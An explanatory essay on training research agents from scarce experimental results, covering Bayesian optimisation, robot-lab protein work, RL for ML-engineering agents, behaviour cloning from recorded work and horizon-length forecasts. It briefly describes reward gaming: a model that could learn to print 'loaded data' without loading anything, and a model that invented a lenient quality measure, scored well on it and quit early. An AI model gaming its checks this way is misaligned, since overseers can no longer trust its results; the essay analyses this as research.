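Each laboratory experiment uses up materials and takes days, so an agent that runs experiments has few results to learn from, like an agent that runs shops. People call three different things "learning" from experiments, and it helps to separate them before asking how to train on so few results.

A *weight update* changes the model's parameters, as reinforcement learning does, so the model also behaves differently on later tasks. In *search with a fixed model*, a language model reads the earlier results, proposes the next experiments and keeps the best answer. Its parameters stay the same, and when the project ends, only the answer and the notes remain. *Bayesian optimisation* doesn't need a language model. It fits a small statistical model to the results, which predicts an average outcome $\mu(x)$ for any condition $x$ and an uncertainty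 $\sigma(x)$. One common version next tests the condition with the highest

$$\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the method favours unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the predicted yield is 70%, give or take 2 points, at a familiar temperature and 62%, give or take 8, at an untested one. With $\kappa=2$ the scores are 74 and 78, so the next experiment tries the new temperature.

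### Two hundred experiments

Suppose a laboratory can run 200 experiments and wants to find the best of 100 recipes for growing a culture. The recipes' true yields have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has a random error of 5 points.

A simple search tests every recipe once, then retests the ten best ten times each, which cuts the random error to about 1.6 points. It will usually find the best recipe or one within a few points of it. Bayesian optimisation can often do this with fewer experiments, because similar recipes tend to have similar yields, so each result is also evidence about recipes like it.

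Group-relative training with 16 attempts per group gets 12 updates out of the same budget. If the policy starts by picking recipes at random, the best one has only a 15% chance of appearing in the first group. If the updates are small, the policy still chooses almost at random at the end of training, and if they are large, it settles on whatever did well in the first group or two, including recipes that were merely lucky. Group-relative training also uses each result for only one update, while the other methods use all earlier results to make each choice. The trainer could record the best recipe found along the way, but that would be search rather than training the policy.

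A language model has read a lot of biology and wouldn't start at random. That helps, but it helps search just as much.

Updating a model's weights makes more sense when the results are useful for later tasks. If the laboratory improves 1,000 different cultures with 200 experiments each, a model could learn from the 200,000 results which ingredients to try first. It might then need only 50 experiments for the next culture.

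### From microdroplets to robot laboratories

Early reinforcement learning in chemistry relied on this kind of transfer. In 2017 Zhenpeng Zhou, Xiaocheng Li and Richard Zare of Stanford University trained a small network on simulated reactions, then used it to choose conditions for four real ones. They ran the real reactions in microdroplets, where reactions go much faster than in a flask, and found the best conditions within 30 minutes. The network needed 71% fewer steps than a standard search algorithm. They also updated its weights on real results, and training on one reaction improved its performance on another. But most of its training trials were simulated, so they cost almost nothing.

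In 2021 Benjamin Shields, Abigail Doyle and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Bayesian optimisation, which had no such training, needed fewer experiments on average than expert chemists and engineers. The experts chose conditions in an online game based on real reactions.

The largest published experiment with a language model used search. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robot laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without living cells. GPT-5 designed the recipes, robots prepared them in 20-microlitre drops, and the protein yields went back to GPT-5 as data files. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes about 36,000 recipes tested in six rounds over six months. The best one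 made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

Smith and colleagues do not describe updating GPT-5's weights, though they say the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. There were enough results for fifty updates of 512 episodes each, or 25,600 episodes in total, but they arrived in only six rounds. Even at the pace of the last three rounds, which took two months, fifty rounds would take almost three years. All the recipes were for the same process, so a policy trained on them might learn little about anything else.

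The saving comes from a new mixture that costs about 23% less per litre and makes 27% more protein. However, the $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures, and part of the higher yield may be due to Ginkgo's staff, who improved the cell extract and changed the DNA halfway through the project. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 also got internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record, so it's hard to say which change mattered most. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents, and that the result covers only one protein.

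Smith and colleagues can't say whether GPT-5 searched more efficiently than a Bayesian optimiser, because they did not give one the same robots and budget. A Bayesian optimiser can only adjust the ingredients it is given, but GPT-5 suggested more than 20 that were not on its list, and several ended up in the best recipes.

Periodic Labs was founded by the former OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus and the materials scientist Ekin Dogus Cubuk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes the company's plan to update a model's weights by reinforcement learning, with physical experiments as the signal. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray measurements of materials. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that the company trained the model further on data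 from its own laboratory, and that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's benchmark. That training could have been imitation of correct interpretations rather than reinforcement learning, and reading a measurement is a much shorter task than planning a research programme. The number of experiments used doesn't seem to be public.

Even less is public about Lila Sciences, which also combines AI with robot laboratories. Newsroom America reports that in December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a project that will use Lila's AI and laboratories to test coolants, fuels and packaging. The commitment suggests commercial interest, but Amazon made it before there were any results, and it doesn't show whether Lila will update a model's weights.

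### Quick programs crowd out good ones

Weight updates are easier to try in AI research, because an experiment is a program and some programs finish in seconds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters on 12 data-science competitions from MLE-bench. In each attempt, the model wrote a program that trained a predictor, and the reward was the predictor's score on held-out data.

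Their first problem was that programs take different amounts of time. Asynchronous training doesn't wait for every attempt, so quick programs supply more of the data. In a training period of length $T$, Yang and colleagues estimate the number of completed runs of program $x$ as

$$n_x\approx\frac{\pi(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where $\Delta t_x$ is its running time. They correct for this by multiplying each attempt's contribution to the update by its duration:

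$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_k \Delta t_k\,\hat A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$$

Suppose a computer divides 100 minutes equally between a one-minute program and a better one that takes ten minutes:

| Program | Completed runs | Advantage per run | Total without weighting | Total weighted by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50 | +1 | 50 | 50 |
| Slow | 5 | +3 | 15 | 150 |

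Without the weights, training pushes harder towards the quick program, although the slow one is three times as far above average. The weights restore the ratio of 1 to 3. (In practice, Yang and colleagues divide the durations by the batch average to keep updates from getting too large.)

This correction assumes that the policy's probabilities determine each program's share of machine time. If each machine instead picks a new program whenever the old one finishes, both programs will eventually complete equally often, and weighting by duration would favour the slow one too much. Quick programs would still have an advantage if slow ones timed out, or if the policy changed before the slow ones finished.

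In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, the agent with ordinary training settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower method scored 0.65. With the weighting, the agent found slower and better programs, and its best scores improved by 3.85% on average across tasks. The average running time still fell during training, partly because good programs tend to be fast.

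Partial credit made a bigger difference, improving the best scores by 22%. A program that crashes while saving its answers is much closer to working than one that can't load the data, but both fail. Yang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model insert print statements after stages such as loading the data and training the predictor. The copy was frozen because a model that wrote its own print statements could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any. A failed program scores −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, up to seven, while a valid submission gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1. A failed program therefore can't score above −9.3, so a model always scores higher by finishing than by collecting stages.

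The trained model also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger fixed model that searched for solutions using a program called AIDE. It did better on eight of the eleven competitions where Claude produced a valid submission, and Yang and colleagues report an average advantage of 22%. Running another fixed model, GPT-4o, for 100 hours instead of 24 made little difference.

But the comparison favours the trained model. Its reward was its score on the test data, and the published result is the best of 128 final attempts by that same score, whereas agents on MLE-bench normally learn only whether their submission is valid. Yang and colleagues also chose competitions where the small model could already produce a valid submission, and trained it separately for each one. They used weight updates to find a good answer to one problem at a time, which took one to three days on eight processors, and did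 not test whether the model got better at data science in general.

Larger fixed models often still outperform models trained on these tasks. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The model scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics benchmark, compared with 33.3 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Training an agent to train agents

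In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, Dan Austin, a software engineer who publishes as Danau5tin, describes trying to teach an agent a more general research skill: designing reinforcement-learning runs for small language models. Given a goal, the agent writes the practice tasks, the reward rules and the settings. A computer then trains a small model once with that design and tests it on hidden questions. The result forms part of the reward used to update the agent's weights.

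The project ran about 1,750 of these training jobs over 54 updates. In *AI Trains AI* (2026), 60% of the reward depended on the small model's results, 35% on submitting valid designs efficiently and 5% on speed. The agent first learned to submit designs that ran. The small models did not improve much until the second half of training. By then the agent was choosing the larger of two available starting models 95% of the time, up from 42%. This change was sensible, but a sentence in the agent's instructions could have produced it without any training jobs.

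The agent's average reward on a type of task it had never practised rose from 0.399 to 0.545 after 34 updates, then fell to 0.492 by the end of training. Each average comes from only ten attempts, and Austin released the version with the highest average, so the true improvement is probably smaller than the measured one.

More worryingly, a bug in an earlier version of the project kept one part of the score, worth 40% of the reward, from ever registering, yet the total reward kept rising. A rising reward curve can't reveal this sort of mistake. Austin found the bug, threw away the trained agent and started again, which in a laboratory would have required another set of real experiments.

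Agents left to design their own training runs rarely choose reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights ten hours to improve a language model, and all of them mainly trained it to imitate worked examples, which was probably reasonable in so little time. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* instead updates the agent's own weights using results from real experiments. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 495 steps to edit a program that trains another language model, and rewarded it for how well that second model predicted text.

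### Twelve hours with a fixed model

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how far search can get in a half-day attempt. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and would each take a human expert 57 hours on average. An agent can test its work locally without limit and submit it to a hidden grader for a score or comments. The weights never change, so what *EdgeBench* calls "learning" is the agent's use of its own files, notes and feedback.

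| Model | Score after 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |

Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely follows the curve

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the eventual ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about a point. *EdgeBench* calls this a scaling law and derives it from a model in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock others. The fit is useful for forecasting but weak evidence for that explanation. A best-so-far score can only rise, an average over many tasks is bound to be smooth, and several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

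On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for twelve hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. So the notes and partial solutions from earlier hours added about seven points. Training on long research tasks cut into fresh two-hour episodes would give the agent no practice at building on such earlier work.

One agent spent its twelve hours reconstructing a published gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which noticeably improved on its previous best. After broad changes to its signal processing stopped helping, it learned from the feedback that its main weakness was its estimates of the colliding objects' speed and separation. Working on those estimates in the fifth hour produced the largest jump. A fixed model can evidently use feedback well within a task,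 but it starts the next task with the same weights.

### What to reward in research

Each of these tasks has a score that can be computed within a day or so. Much research has no such score, and even a direct measurement can be misleading.

Noise is the most familiar problem. Early in the Ginkgo project, repeated measurements of the same recipe typically varied by over 40% of their average. Staff reduced this to about 17% by changing some of the ingredient solutions. Each recipe was normally measured four times, but detecting a 10% difference between two recipes at two standard errors takes about 128 measurements of each at 40% noise and 23 at 17%.

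Selecting the recipe with the highest score makes measurement noise a bigger problem. If 100 equally good recipes are each measured once, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will appear about 12 points better than it is. A policy rewarded for its best result would learn to try many recipes with highly variable results. Retesting the top scorers before giving any reward mostly removes this incentive, but requires more experiments.

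A convenient measurement may also be a poor proxy for the real goal. Ginkgo's lowest-cost recipe in test tubes yielded 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells used for screening, while another recipe yielded 0.78 in the wells but cost more in test tubes. The gap is wider in Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, which tested seven language models on finding new materials for computer chips. The best model found four materials per run that passed the benchmark's computer simulations, but only one material from any of the models had a plausible way to make it. Training on the simulation results would reward many materials that nobody can produce.

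Grading experimental plans may not be a good substitute for running the experiments. In some rounds of the Ginkgo project, a second language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Designs with high and low scores both produced good recipes, and results kept improving in rounds without scoring.

It is hard to predict the value of research from past papers because journals publish so few failures. Fedus said on a podcast, which 机器之心 reported on, that nearly all the materials results online are successes, and that papers leave out important details of how the results were obtained. A critic trained on those papers would have very few examples of failing projects to learn from. The delay is even longer when the outcome is whether other scientists use a discovery five years later. Predicted citations could replace that outcome as the reward,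 but a policy trained on them would learn to write about popular subjects.

An agent may also have to choose which question to work on. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering an easy question and a 5% chance of answering a hard one that is worth 100 times as much. The hard question is the better choice, with an expected value of 5 against 0.9, but a pass/fail reward would teach the agent to choose the easy one. Rewarding the hard answer with 100 points would fix this, but somebody has to know what the answer is worth, and there is a 44% chance that sixteen attempts at the question would all fail.

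For now, people mostly make this choice. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes that scientists decide which experiments to pursue while AI keeps track of how each result bears on each hypothesis. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to remain central to framing problems. One exception is the project described in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, in which GPT-5.4 and the company's own system picked the research area, rated the proposals and ran the experiments. The project led to an improved reaction for making drug-like molecules. However, training a model to choose questions well would require the outcomes of many such choices, including bad ones.

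## Recorded human work as training data

People run shops and finish month-long projects, and they do much of this work on computers. A trainer could record it and train a model to copy what they did, instead of having the model attempt each job thousands of times.

Training on recorded work would save a lot of waiting, because a company can record a thousand shop managers in the same month, whereas fifty sequential updates on month-long episodes would take over four years. A recording also gives feedback on every decision. If each of 300 decisions has ten equally likely options, a month's recording carries about 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit in a pass/fail reward. But the recording only shows what the manager chose, not whether the choices were good.

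### From a screen to a training example

The raw recording is usually a video of the screen with a log of mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A collector can add the documents the person worked on, or ask the person to explain each step aloud.

OpenCUA, an open project led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, described in 2025 how to turn recorded computer work into training data. People recorded about 22,600 short tasks on their own computers. Software merged the raw events into actions, such as one click or one typed sentence, and paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, OpenCUA used a frame from before the mouse started moving, because at the moment of a click the pointer is already on the right button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. A language model then wrote the reasoning that might have led to each action, because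 the recordings contained none.

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. Over $n$ recordings, it minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting the next word instead of the next action. The policy doesn't act during this training, so there are no episodes to wait for.

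### Employers and contractors

Meta made the best-known attempt to record office work. In April 2026 it began installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Meta told staff that its models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a longer-term aim of having agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

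In leaked audio, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire (*Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*). Recording employees is also cheap, because the company already pays them for the work.

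Many employees objected, worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Bosworth had ruled out an opt-out on work laptops, but after more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The software ran only on US computers but could also capture messages from colleagues elsewhere, which raised questions under European data-protection law (HR Grapevine, 2026).

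Meta then paused the programme after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. In *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a spokesperson says the company had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. By mid-September the petition had over 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Business Standard reports that Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data, but had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

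Zuckerberg had also assured staff that content was "sort of stripped out as much as is possible", according to DIGIT. Removing content protects privacy but makes the recordings less useful. Clicks without content may be enough to teach a model to use a dropdown menu, but it can't learn from them how to bargain with a supplier.

Through the data company Handshake AI, OpenAI has asked contractors for finished work instead of recordings. It wanted real files from past or current jobs, such as documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories, together with the original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. For removing private material, OpenAI provides a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing", but lawyers cited by Storyboard18 see a serious intellectual-property risk in relying on contractors to recognise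 what is confidential. A former employer may also own the files, and a contractor can't consent on its behalf.

Smaller companies pay people by the hour. OpenTrain AI, a job board, advertised a three-to-four-week contract for recording and reviewing computer workflows. *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* reports that the app Luel buys screen recordings and pays $6.60 for an hour of first-person video of any hands-on activity, which is less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

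Pay varies greatly with skill. The table adds AITraining.jobs' median pay for robotics data, from *AI Video Evaluator*, and its December 2026 rates for professionals, from *The AI Training Rate Card*. The professional rates cover AI-training work in general, including grading answers, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a recording.

| Work | Pay per hour | Cost of a 160-hour month |
|---|---|---|
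| First-person video, Luel | $6.60 | $1,056 |
| Robotics and physical-AI data, median | $14 | $2,240 |
| Law, medicine and finance, lowest-paying platform | $24 | $3,840 |
| Law, medicine and finance, highest-paying platform | $300 | $48,000 |

A thousand months of recorded work would cost $2.2 million at $14 an hour, about as much as 25,600 months in a simulated shop, and $48 million at $300 an hour. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published how many hours or files it collected.

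### How copying errors add up

A policy trained to copy recorded human work makes occasional mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it finishes 37% of 100-step runs without one, but only 5% of 300-step runs and under 1% of 500-step runs.

Many mistakes are harmless, but some put the policy in a situation that the recordings don't contain. A good manager rarely runs out of milk, so her recordings contain little about what to do with an empty shelf and angry customers. The policy may then make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

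The classic analysis assumes the worst. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a slip in situations that the expert reaches, and suppose each step can earn a reward of up to 1. If the policy earns nothing after its first slip, a slip at step $t$ costs at most $H-t+1$, and the expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon\,(H-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\le\epsilon H^2$$

If the policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, it could lose 45 steps' worth of reward over a 300-step task. Doubling the task's length makes the loss about four times as large.

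Expert correction reduces this loss. In the DAgger algorithm, the policy attempts the task, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would take. Training on these labels teaches the policy how to recover from mistakes. If a mistake adds at most $\mu$ to the loss before the policy recovers, the total loss is about $\mu\epsilon H$, which grows only linearly with the horizon. With $\mu=5$, the loss in the example drops from 45 to 1.5.

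Correcting an agent that runs a shop is still slow and costly, because the half-trained agent has to run the business for a month while a manager judges all 300 of its decisions. Correction also helps little with a mistake that nobody can undo, such as signing a bad ten-year lease.

### When the horizon stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can do much better than the classic bound. The proof counts episodes instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, and let $R$ be the most reward that an episode can earn. In episodes without a disagreement, the copy earns what the expert would, so its average loss is at most $R\rho$.

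It doesn't matter whether the expert or the copy is acting when somebody measures $\rho$, because both reach the same situations until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it, and the unfamiliar situations that follow a slip don't count again. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, minimising the logarithmic loss above gives, with probability $1-\delta$,

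$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{copy})\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the average return, $n$ is the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could produce. The horizon doesn't appear. With a single pass/fail reward, $R=1$ however long the episode is. If every step can earn 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows linearly, as it does with expert correction.

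This is compatible with the arithmetic of slips because the slip rate can fall below 1%. A longer recording contains more examples of the same rule, so the policy can learn the rule more accurately. If the slip rate falls from 1% in 100-step tasks to 0.2% in 500-step tasks, the share of runs with no slips stays at about 37%.

The result has three main conditions. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as a neural network normally does, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon. The expert must be consistent. If she varies her choices, the guaranteed error may shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

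Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The copy's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and on the Atari game it shrank slightly. But the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which had no information that the copy lacked. A human expert can have such information. If a shop manager places an order because a friend told her about a street festival, a policy that sees only her screen cannot reproduce that decision. The first condition then fails, and errors may again compound over a long horizon.

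The guarantee also needs a lot of recordings. For a policy with only 26 bytes of trainable parameters, like the add-on that Morris and colleagues trained for mathematics, limiting the shortfall to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 recordings. Practical training usually needs far fewer than worst-case theory suggests, but the formula gives a small company little assurance.

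### Minecraft and desktop software

Online videos of people using computers rarely come with a log of their keystrokes. In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this for the video game Minecraft by training a model to infer a player's action from the frames before and after it. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors whose keys and mouse were logged. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the later frames show its result. For example, if the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left.

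The model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the researchers trained a policy to copy the labelled actions. The policy learned to chop down trees and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 1,000 actions. After reinforcement learning with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, the policy made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes of about 12,000 actions each. The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from a random policy. So the policy needed both the copying and many trials in a game that resets instantly.

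Researchers have since used similar methods on desktop software. VideoAgentTrek, a 2025 project, extracted about 1.5 million actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. Adding them to training raised a model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. OpenCUA's largest model, trained on directly recorded tasks with added reasoning, reached 45% on the same benchmark. The two projects used different models, so the difference in their scores doesn't isolate the value of recording actions directly. OpenCUA's recorded tasks averaged only about 19 steps. Commercial agents have since done much better on such benchmarks, but their developers rarely disclose how much recorded human work they used.

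### Copying a stronger model

A stronger model can also make the recordings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that builds command-line tasks from real professional problems and records a model solving them.

Tasks built automatically are often easier than they look. A task may ask for a new function when the supplied files already contain one, leaving only a constant to change. TerminalHorizon therefore tests a task on an agent that took no part in building it, checks which parts of the intended work the agent could skip, and rebuilds the task to require them. It then adds further requirements that depend on earlier results.

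The system produced 1,535 task environments in 25 fields, including payroll and astronomy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice, and Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the recordings. These averaged 53 exchanges with the computer, compared with 4 to 16 for nine other collections of tasks. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to imitate the recordings, with no reinforcement learning, and its scores rose on all twelve benchmarks tested. These are some of them:

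| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench | Delivery, travel and local services | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The AIME gain is two more problems out of 30, but the first three gains are large. The model scored 55.8% on the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8% for the same base model trained on 32,000 recordings from another system. Comparing the number of recordings probably exaggerates the saving in data, because TerminalHorizon's recordings are unusually long.

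Many of the recordings also seem to show failed attempts. In a sample of 100 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed half. If that rate held across all the tasks, at least 46% of the recordings kept for training ended in failure. These failed attempts could still teach the model how to investigate a problem or respond to an error, which a polished human demonstration may not.

Zou and colleagues also gave the model four research problems with a 12-hour limit on each. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100:

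| Problem | Score before training | Score after training | Hours used before | Hours used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a warehouse robot's route | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Estimating friction on a seabed | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Playing the puzzle game 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 12 |

On the 3D scans, the original model invented its own quality measure, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The measure rewarded agreement with one camera view, so the model had left out surfaces visible only from other views. The trained model ran into the same problem, but it checked where its points came from and designed a better test. On the warehouse problem, both models found good solutions, but the original model later removed a key improvement and submitted the worse version. Each result comes from a single run,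 so the size of the gains is uncertain, but the models differed greatly in how long they kept working.

Training on more long recordings isn't always better, so *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* tested a way to select them. It first trained a model on the openings of recordings, then only on the continuations to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. Compared with training on all the long recordings, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14. Using half of the long data still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. However, the filter risks discarding unfamiliar techniques, which may be the ones the model most needs to learn.

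Recordings made by a model include its written reasoning and all its inputs, without anyone giving up privacy. But a model can only demonstrate work that it can already do at least partly. No model has been shown to run a shop well for a month, so for now recordings of that work would have to come from people.

### What recordings leave out

A screen recording of a manager's work may show ten minutes without activity, followed by a 5% price rise. She might have been checking a competitor's prices on her phone or having lunch. A language model can write a plausible reason for the price rise, as in OpenCUA, but if that reason is wrong, the policy learns the wrong rule. Asking her to think aloud would help, though it would slow her down and she may not know why she did some things.

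Finished work leaves out even more. An uploaded business plan doesn't contain the versions its author abandoned. Those versions would show a model which approaches fail and how to notice when they are failing. Even a complete recording can't show what would have happened if the person had chosen another supplier.

Unlike offline reinforcement learning, copying alone tends towards the level of the people recorded, though it can exceed them somewhat. For example, if five managers face the same two options and each independently picks the worse one 10% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. A policy that always takes the most common choice therefore beats every one of them. But this needs many recordings of the same situation, and it doesn't help with mistakes that most managers share.

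A model that only matched human work would still do better than leading models did in Hong's test, and it could also work faster than the person it learned from.

### Combining recordings with trials

Recordings are probably most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, because training a model to copy them can raise its pass rate enough for most groups of attempts to contain a success. KLong prepared its model this way with recordings of Claude, splitting those too long for the model's context window into overlapping pieces.

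In a real shop, each reinforcement learning update would still take a month, so training on recordings beforehand has to replace most of those updates. Reinforcement learning can also erase what the policy learned from the recordings. Baker and colleagues prevented this in Minecraft by penalising the policy for drifting too far from the version trained on video.

Recordings can also suggest subgoals. Suppose 80% of profitable months include an agreement with a second supplier in the first week, compared with 40% of unprofitable ones. A trainer could reward that agreement so that the agent gets some feedback after a week. But busy shops may both need a second supplier and earn more, in which case the agreement doesn't cause the profit. Checking this requires a trial in which some shops look for a second supplier and others don't.

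The files that OpenAI requested could also help with grading. The original request can serve as the task, and the finished file as an example of acceptable work. A grader shouldn't only reward similarity to that file, because a different result may be just as good. Recordings of a manager correcting an employee's draft would be more useful, because each correction identifies a specific fault that the grader can look for in the agent's work.

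## Whether training on short tasks gives ability on long ones

Recordings of people at work can prepare an agent for a month-long job, but the agent still needs tasks to attempt during the reinforcement learning that follows. The cheapest option is to train only on short tasks and rely on the ability carrying over to long ones. An influential 2020 forecast gave a lot of weight to the possibility that it wouldn't carry over.

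### A multiplier on the cost of training

In her *Biological Anchors* report, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities. One factor was the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model has to process before the trainer can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. She measured it in seconds of human-like thinking rather than in number of decisions. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company may give none for months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the horizon for running a company at up to 100 million times the horizon for balancing a pole.

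The horizon multiplies the whole cost:

$$C = F\times H\times D$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations for one second of thinking, $H$ is the effective horizon in seconds, and $D$ is the number of pieces of feedback that a model of that size needs. A reader commenting on that article recalls Cotra's values as about $10^{16}$ for $F$ and $10^{14}$ for $D$. With those values, a horizon of ten seconds gives $10^{31}$ operations, a horizon of about a day gives $10^{35}$, and one of about three years gives $10^{38}$. Cotra's estimates covered roughly that range. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations.

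The straight line that Hilton and colleagues later measured on handwritten digits is the same idea on a small scale. The multiplication assumes that every piece of feedback comes from a full-length task. But a model gets feedback after every token in pretraining, and a trainer can then move on to short tasks and use long ones only at the end. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model to build repositories on about 17 billion tokens of long attempts, less than a five-hundredth of the $10^{13}$ tokens that Ord assumed for GPT-4's pretraining.

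*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback long before the annual results. It concludes, with little confidence, that forecasters can't in practice use a task's horizon to estimate its training cost. Nobody knows how to split a long task into its shorter feedback loops, or how much each one matters.

Cotra's forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s, which now looks far too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mostly to faster growth in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It grew by 10.7 times a year, when she had expected about 3.6. The retrospective finds that horizons mattered less because the most plausible one, of hours to days, is near the average of them all, so the different horizons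 roughly cancel out. That is fair for the average, but the gap between $10^{31}$ and $10^{38}$ still equals nearly seven years of progress at 10.7 times a year.

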